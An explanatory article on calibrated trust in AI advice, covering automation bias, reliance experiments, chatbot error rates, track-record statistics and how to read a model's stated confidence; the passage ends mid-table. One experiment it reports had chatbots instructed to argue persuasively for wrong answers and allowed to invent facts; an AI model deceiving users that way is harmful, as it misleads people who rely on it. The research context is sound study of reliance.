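# Calibrated trust in AI advice: weighing it against other evidence and recognising its limits

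## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how likely the system is to be right on the question at hand. The idea grew out of research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. Psychologists, computer scientists and doctors now apply it to chatbots and other systems that give advice. A person with calibrated trust can follow good advice and turn down bad advice, even though both tend to be written equally fluently.

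Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, so the right answer is that he should not do so without asking his doctor. His *trust* is his attitude towards the chatbot. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave the definition that most later work uses: trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. His *reliance* is what he does, whether he takes the ibuprofen, leaves it in the cupboard or phones a pharmacist first. Taking the pill after the chatbot wrongly says the combination is safe would be *overreliance*, the acceptance of wrong advice, while taking it despite a correct warning would be *underreliance*, the rejection of correct advice. *Appropriate reliance*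 means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude of trust, that attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and people act on the intention only if circumstances allow. A person may trust a system but have no time to consult it, or may find that consulting it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability.

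### Why the right average is not enough

A person can have the right amount of trust in a system overall and still rely on it badly. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 80 of its answers. At best, these are the 80 right ones. But a user who can't tell which answers are right and accepts 80 at random will, on average, accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. That makes 32 errors, compared with 20 for someone who accepts every answer. At worst, the user accepts all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, which makes 40 errors.

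These users differ in *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how much they trust the AI overall. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, therefore describes appropriate reliance by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The ideal user scores 100% on both. The coin-tosser scores 80% and 20%, and the person who accepts everything scores 100% and 0%.

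Researchers often combine the two rates into one score, which can mislead. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another when written explanations were added to an AI's advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Explanations made participants more likely to accept advice, and this effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants had become better at telling the two apart.

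### Origins in research on automation

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study focused on trust in automation to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for what goes wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the danger was. If a danger occurs once in a thousand cases, an alarm that sounds wrongly in 1% of normal cases will give about ten false alarms for every true one, and people will learn to ignore it. They also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers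 automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator.

Lee and See opened their review with cases of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The second problem also occurs in medicine, in a form close to the warfarin case. Wong and colleagues note that clinicians override many of the medication warnings from prescribing software because the warnings are so frequent and unspecific.

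Lee and See then separated three properties of trust. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. *Resolution* is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A user whose trust rises only from 75% to 80% while the system's accuracy ranges from 40% to 99% has poor resolution, and so does the coin-tosser above, whose average is perfect. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or circumstances. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function separately, and might accept a chatbot's account of what warfarin does while doubting its advice on the dose. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with circumstances, for example when the question is about a drug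 released last month.

People who are inclined to trust automation may be better at detecting its failures. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggested, as something still to be investigated, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust both up and down.

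### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In the best-known demonstration with AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast imaging findings, which guides what doctors do next. The system's suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the system credibility, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

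| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, the evidence against it was in the mammogram itself. Yet RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, got fewer than half of those cases right. Experience helped most clearly against false alarms, since inexperienced readers followed suggestions of too high a category significantly more often than the other two groups.

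This result may not fully carry over to real clinics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The 2023 experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not estimate how often such advice misleads them in routine screening. The figure for very experienced readers is also rough because the group had only five members.

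Evidence from real screening looks quite different. Sánchez compares the experiment with MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Any increase in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was within the margin the trial allowed. Any automation bias among the MASAI readers did not cancel the benefit.

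In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice. A further experiment tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. A missing warning can mislead people as a wrong one does, though the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

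### The advice experiment

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, which doesn't show what each radiologist would have concluded alone. In most experiments on reliance, participants therefore answer the question unaided, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that 20 used this sequence.

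Comparing a person's final answer with the one they gave before seeing the advice can show whether they relied on it too much or too little. They have overrelied if they switch from a correct answer to wrong advice, and underrelied if they start with a wrong answer and reject correct advice. When their first answer already agrees with the advice, the final answer gives little information about reliance, because they might have kept it anyway.

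Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a simple online experiment. Participants saw pictures made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour had more squares. An automated aid then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's answer, and asked participants every ten pictures how much they trusted the aid.

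Reliance drifted upwards in the group whose aid was improving and downwards in the group whose aid was getting worse. Holland and colleagues analysed data from 80 people and found a clear difference between the two groups, though neither trend was significant alone. Stated trust hardly changed in either group.

Holland and colleagues acknowledge that asking participants to answer first, as this design does, may change how they see the advice that follows. Outside the laboratory, many people ask a chatbot before they have any answer of their own. The participants are also seldom specialists. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 studies with novices and two with people experienced in the subject or in AI. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI.

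### Trust or reliance as the goal

If people can adjust their reliance while their trust stays flat, trust may not be the right thing to aim at. Other studies add to this doubt. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and agreement with its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. More trusting participants also made less use of the underlying evidence. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics,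 but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers kept them from asking.

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI because they think trust requires more than reliance, such as an expectation of good will, and a machine has no will. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that this may be correct but reply that people treat AI as something to trust anyway. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it, roughly how little a person monitors the system while relying on it. On this account, if two people follow a chatbot's warning about ibuprofen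 but one also phones the pharmacist to check, that person trusts the chatbot less.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI which path is shorter and follows its correct answer. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. They conclude that calibrating trust suits problems with known options and a known right answer, and that researchers have overextended it to decisions where the goals and options are unclear.

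They are right about the limit, but many questions fall within it. Whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin has an answer, and a person can rely on a chatbot well or badly when looking for it. Whether the man should put up with the pain, try something else or see a doctor depends partly on what he wants. For questions that have an answer, reliance is a better target than trust, because reliance is what leads to harm or benefit and researchers can score it against the truth. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that this scoring can be hard for health information, so it studies people's confidence that they can judge when to rely on a chatbot. Trust still matters because it is the expectation a person brings to the next question.

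### Probability, odds and log-odds

Probability is the usual way to put a number on such an expectation. A person who gives the chatbot's answer an 80% chance of being right has calibrated trust if answers of that kind are right about 80% of the time. (The word "calibration" also applies to the confidence an AI states in its own answers, which is calibrated if the claims it rates at 80% prove true about 80% of the time.)

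*Odds* express the same judgement by dividing the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. At 80% the odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 to 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 give 4/5, or 80%. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 (1 to 4) | −1.39 |
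| 50% | 1 (even) | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

On the log-odds scale, zero represents complete uncertainty between true and false, and equal degrees of belief and disbelief lie at equal distances on either side. The scale also spreads out the region near certainty, where percentages bunch together. Going from 99% to 99.9% reduces errors from ten in a thousand answers to one, and in log-odds it is a slightly larger step than going from 50% to 90%. The scale is convenient mainly because independent pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds, add in log-odds.

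## Estimating how reliable the AI is on this kind of question

The best basis for a figure such as 80% is usually how often the AI has been right on similar questions. The first step in weighing an answer is therefore to choose a class of questions like this one and estimate how often the AI gets them wrong.

### Choosing the class

The question about ibuprofen and warfarin is a medical question, a question about drug interactions and a question about warfarin, and a chatbot may have a different error rate in each of these classes. Statisticians call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem. A broad class offers plenty of data but may mix questions the AI handles well with others it handles badly. A narrow class fits the question better, but few people will have checked more than a handful of answers in it.

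A chatbot's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test in which six chatbots, with web search switched on, answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. But accuracy across the chatbots was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages, so the error rate in Hindi was about twice as high. False premises made an even bigger difference. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored 19% to 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise.

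Knowing what causes errors can help in deciding how to group answers. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors to failed searches, in which the chatbot found the wrong source or none. When it found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. For recent events, it may therefore be more useful to group answers by whether the cited page covers the event than by topic.

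A person can also combine the error rate for a broad class of questions with the error rate for a narrow one. The simplest method treats the broad rate as if it came from a fixed number of checked answers, then adds the checked answers from the narrow class. If *b* is the broad error rate, *m* is that fixed number, and *k* is the number of errors in *n* checked answers from the narrow class, the estimated error rate is (*mb* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

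Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of medical questions wrong, and a pharmacist gives that figure the weight of 20 answers (*m* = 20). She checks ten answers about drug interactions and finds four errors. Her estimate is (2 + 4) / (20 + 10), or 20%. If she had found 40 errors in 100 answers, her estimate would be 42/120, or 35%, because her own record would outweigh the general figure. The value of *m* should be small if error rates vary widely within the broad class, as they did in the news test.

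### Why benchmark scores mislead individual users

Many people take an AI's broad error rate from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The usual score is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, shows how much that score leaves out.

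The exam consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. The best five models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%.

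The 86% is not the chance that one answer is right. The single-try score is the kind of score that matters to someone who asks a question once, while the lower score matters to someone who needs the same task done correctly every time. Small differences between models grow quickly when every try must be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

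Errors also cluster, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on a few questions and succeed repeatedly on the rest. If a model failed 3% of the time at random, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time, but Kelly and colleagues found that this happened 86% of the time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and asking such a question again gives the user no warning.

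A question's difficulty for people also doesn't show how a model will do. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64 between their performance. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Someone who picks a class by asking "would this be hard for me?" may therefore pick badly.

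Even a very narrow class of questions can include one that models usually get wrong. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined.

The exam's error rates do not carry over directly to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People working without tools also made errors, answering 91% of the original questions (one per family) correctly.

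### Published error rates in 2026

Error rates vary widely in tests on questions closer to everyday use. In the February news test, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 4.4% of the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 on 15% and the older GPT-4o mini on 31%. These figures are favourable, since the best systems' accuracy fell by a further 11% to 13% when they had to answer without a list of options.

For AI search, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of 4,326 Google searches that the start-up Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. The AI summaries above the search results were wrong 15% of the time with Gemini 2 and 9% with Gemini 3. But the summaries also became harder to check, because the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the correct answers with Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose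 AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the test used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark contained wrong answers, and that its questions did not reflect what people search for. The last objection concerns which class of questions was tested, and it applies to most published error rates.

The figure for politics was much higher. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The gap between this result and the news test is smaller than it looks. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about 34%. Before using a published rate, a reader needs to know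 whether it counts wrong claims or answers with at least one wrong claim.

An AI's measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 20% of the answers had a factual inaccuracy, but 45% had at least one significant issue when poor sourcing and missing context were also counted. The study is from October 2025, so its figures describe older models.

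AI does better or worse on some kinds of question than a user might guess. In a test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a separate test, Full Fact found that chatbots made errors about false claims that were still spreading online. Some corrected themselves once a fact check had appeared, while others repeated the mistake.

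Given these results, 5% to 15% is a reasonable starting estimate of the error rate for a short factual question answered with web search. The estimate should be higher for long answers, very recent claims, local rules and languages other than English.

### What a small sample can show

A person's own checks can improve on that starting point, but more slowly than most people expect. Suppose someone checks 30 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which is 21% for a chatbot that errs on 5% of questions and 4% for one that errs on 10%. A clean record would therefore not be unusual at a 5% error rate.

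Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time. For *n* checked answers, this is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

| Answers checked, with no errors | Exact upper limit on the error rate | Rule of three |
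|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Professional tests have the same limit. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models solved each of the 136 families at least once, but Kelly and colleagues' 95% interval for this 100% score extends down to 97.3%.

A common way to get a best guess of the error rate, rather than an upper limit, is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the record. After 30 correct answers and no errors, it gives an error rate of 1/32, or about 3%, and odds of 31 to 1 that the next answer is right. The uncertainty is still large when some answers are wrong. Three errors in 30 answers are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

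All this assumes that the person picked the answers at random from the class. Thirty correct answers about common painkillers would show little about rare drug interactions.

### Whether people learn from a track record

People rarely do this arithmetic, but they might still develop a sense of how good an adviser is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again.

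In most conditions the adviser was a chatbot that Jones and colleagues had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how many participants switched. The table shows the results by the adviser's record on the first four questions.

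| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answers? | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

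The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, differed only in whether students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those who did relied less on a chatbot that had been wrong. Those who didn't were as likely to follow the chatbot on the fifth question when it had been wrong all four times before as when it had always been right. They were unsure about that question, which helps to explain why so many followed the chatbot. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

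The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was a mistake. The adviser's record again affected switching when students received feedback. Without feedback, the switching rates were 38% and 48%, a difference within chance. Some students saw only a line stating the supposed correct answer, with no argument. They switched less often, but the adviser's record affected them in a similar way, so people may learn from a record without building rapport with the chatbot.

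In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across all five questions, participants agreed with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record increased agreement with the chatbot much more than with people, possibly because the human advisers often explained right answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

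Reliance on the chatbot started high. On the first question of the fourth experiment, before the chatbot had any record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bad results lowered reliance more clearly than good results raised it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in a simulation of course planning with 157 participants. A human adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, but an AI that visibly corrected them gained no extra trust.

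The students needed to be told the correct answers because, without them, a person can judge an adviser only against what they already know, and the students' own knowledge was little help on these questions. They got about half of them right, which is no better than guessing. Across the experiments, even answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. Students also couldn't judge a chatbot's accuracy by how often it agreed with them, because every chatbot, whatever its accuracy, agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two.

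Outside the experiment, people can often judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did this partly by noticing how well the advice fitted their own knowledge. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about drugs can do the same. The experiments therefore show that feedback is necessary when people know little about the subject, and people often ask a chatbot for that reason.

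The students did notice some falsehoods. In the second experiment, during the first four questions, the chatbot that was always right persuaded over 83% of the students who disagreed with it, while the one that was always wrong persuaded over 53%. But this greater resistance to the wrong chatbot did not carry over to the fifth question. The students' behaviour also did not match their stated opinions, as in other research on trust and reliance. In the first experiment, students rated the chatbot that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice.

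The chatbot's instructions limit what these results show about ordinary use. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to persuade and allowed them to make things up. A chatbot that is wrong by accident might hedge or contradict itself, which could give users more warning. Ordinary chatbots are also not wrong every time. If one were, it would be as useful as a perfect adviser on two-option questions, because a person could choose the opposite answer. The participants also had no money at stake and held only five short conversations, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

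Feedback may show people that an adviser is often wrong without showing them which recommendations to reject. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 nurses and doctors 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. Across all the cases, they accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The study was a small online pilot, and nobody verified the participants' credentials.

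### Building a track record

Feedback is important but seldom arrives by itself, so regular users of an AI have to create it, and a simple log is enough. For each question, they record the date, the model, the type of question, the AI's answer and their own estimate of the chance that it is right. They need to write down the estimate before checking the answer, because errors look obvious afterwards. If answers they rated at 80% prove right only 60% of the time, they trust the AI too much on that type of question. Keeping the log also gives them practice at making these estimates, and they can add a column for the AI's stated confidence.

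Checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking, so the person checks a random sample, for example by rolling a die and checking whenever it shows a six. People who check only the answers that look suspicious never learn how often the convincing ones are wrong. The check needs a source other than the chatbot, such as the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Someone who asks 24 questions of one kind each week will check about four a week and reach 30 checked answers in roughly two months.

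The model may change before then. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A new version can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the sixteen-answer measure, compared with 50% for Claude Fable 5.1.

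A new model therefore needs a new record. The old error rate can still serve as the broad class in the formula above, with a small *m*. A person can also use Full Fact's method of repeating the same questions on a small scale, by keeping a dozen questions from their own field, with answers they have already verified, and asking the chatbot those questions after each update. If it answers all twelve correctly, its error rate could still be more than 20%, but several wrong answers would be an early reason to stop relying on the old record.

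## Reading the AI's stated confidence

A track record gives an error rate for a kind of question, but it doesn't show whether the answer on the screen is one of the wrong ones. For that, people look at how sure the AI seems. A chatbot may give a percentage, hedge with a word such as "probably", write in a fluent and assured tone, or give a different answer when someone asks again. (Explanations and citations can also make an answer seem surer, but they are more useful as things to check.)

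### Where the signals come from

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. These probabilities are a measure of certainty, but most chatbots do not display them. When a user repeats a question, the model will give the same answer nearly every time if it puts most of its probability on that answer, but its answers will vary if it spreads the probability over several.

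The model writes "85%" or "probably" in the same way as the rest of its reply, so these words need not match its internal probabilities. Its tone comes partly from training. Developers adjust chatbots using scoring systems that stand in for human preferences, and these systems tend to favour high confidence, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) note in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

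Terranova and colleagues compared these signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. The order differs in other tests. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which an AI places pieces by following a person's instructions. The AI's internal probabilities averaged 97%, but it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. The probabilities it stated on request were much closer to its accuracy. A user therefore can't assume that one kind of signal is best for every model and task.

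### Hedges and tone

Chatbots normally write in plain, confident sentences, whether or not the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions and recorded when the models hedged without being asked to. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

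AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' wording scored 0.56.

Sadi and colleagues also removed essential information from each question, leaving, for example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of these guesses were wrong. They hedged the wrong guesses about as rarely as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions. The researchers had told the models to be concise and had turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the models might hedge more in ordinary use.

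When a model does hedge, its wording can help show how likely the answer is to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often versions of Qwen and Llama, two families of open-weight models, were right when they answered from their own knowledge. Answers with words such as "I am confident" were right 80% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama, compared with 28% and 30% for answers with words such as "not sure". But Qwen used no such words in 67% of its answers, and only 59% of those were right. A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but answers without one still need checking.

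Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper limit for the probability an AI seemed to assign to its answer. For a single expression, the average gap between the two limits was 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Japanese speakers interpreted expressions of high certainty as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did.

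Hedges help readers only if they appear on the answers readers should doubt. In an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, 210 people judged recorded moves from the puzzle. When they saw the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong moves only. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones. But a real AI can't reliably identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely differed between right and wrong moves, people followed the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

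### Repeated answers

Asking a chatbot the same question again is an easy way to test its answer. If the question has only one right answer and the chatbot gives two different ones, at least one must be wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question and model setting. Agreement among answers was only weakly correlated with accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The larger GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate.

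Agreement between repeated answers is a better sign of correctness when a model is usually right, but the remaining errors are hard to expose by asking again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 92% to 97% of the questions in an official law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 97% correctly. The leading models repeated their few errors in all five answers. Models also repeated many of their errors on every try in *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google researchers' benchmark of questions that are easy for people.

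### Percentages and expected calibration error

On easy factual questions, a model's stated percentage confidence can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than whether it gives the same answer when asked again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 99 trivia questions, scoring how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated percentages scored 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash, while agreement with three further answers scored 0.79 and 0.77. These scores are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors.

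An AI's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer the same but reworded the request, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong instead of right. Rewording changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across the 80% mark. A user who checks every answer below 80% would therefore have checked different answers depending on the wording.

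Percentages tend to be less accurate on harder tasks. To measure how far they are off, researchers often use *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In symbols,

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |*conf<sub>b</sub>* − *acc<sub>b</sub>*|

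where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number, *conf<sub>b</sub>* is the group's average stated confidence and *acc<sub>b</sub>* is the share that were right.

The table applies this to results from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Luis Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez asked AI models 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of made-up finance and insurance documents in which irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. The answers in the table are from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

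| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0% | 75.0 | 1.2 |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 52.7 | 1.3 |
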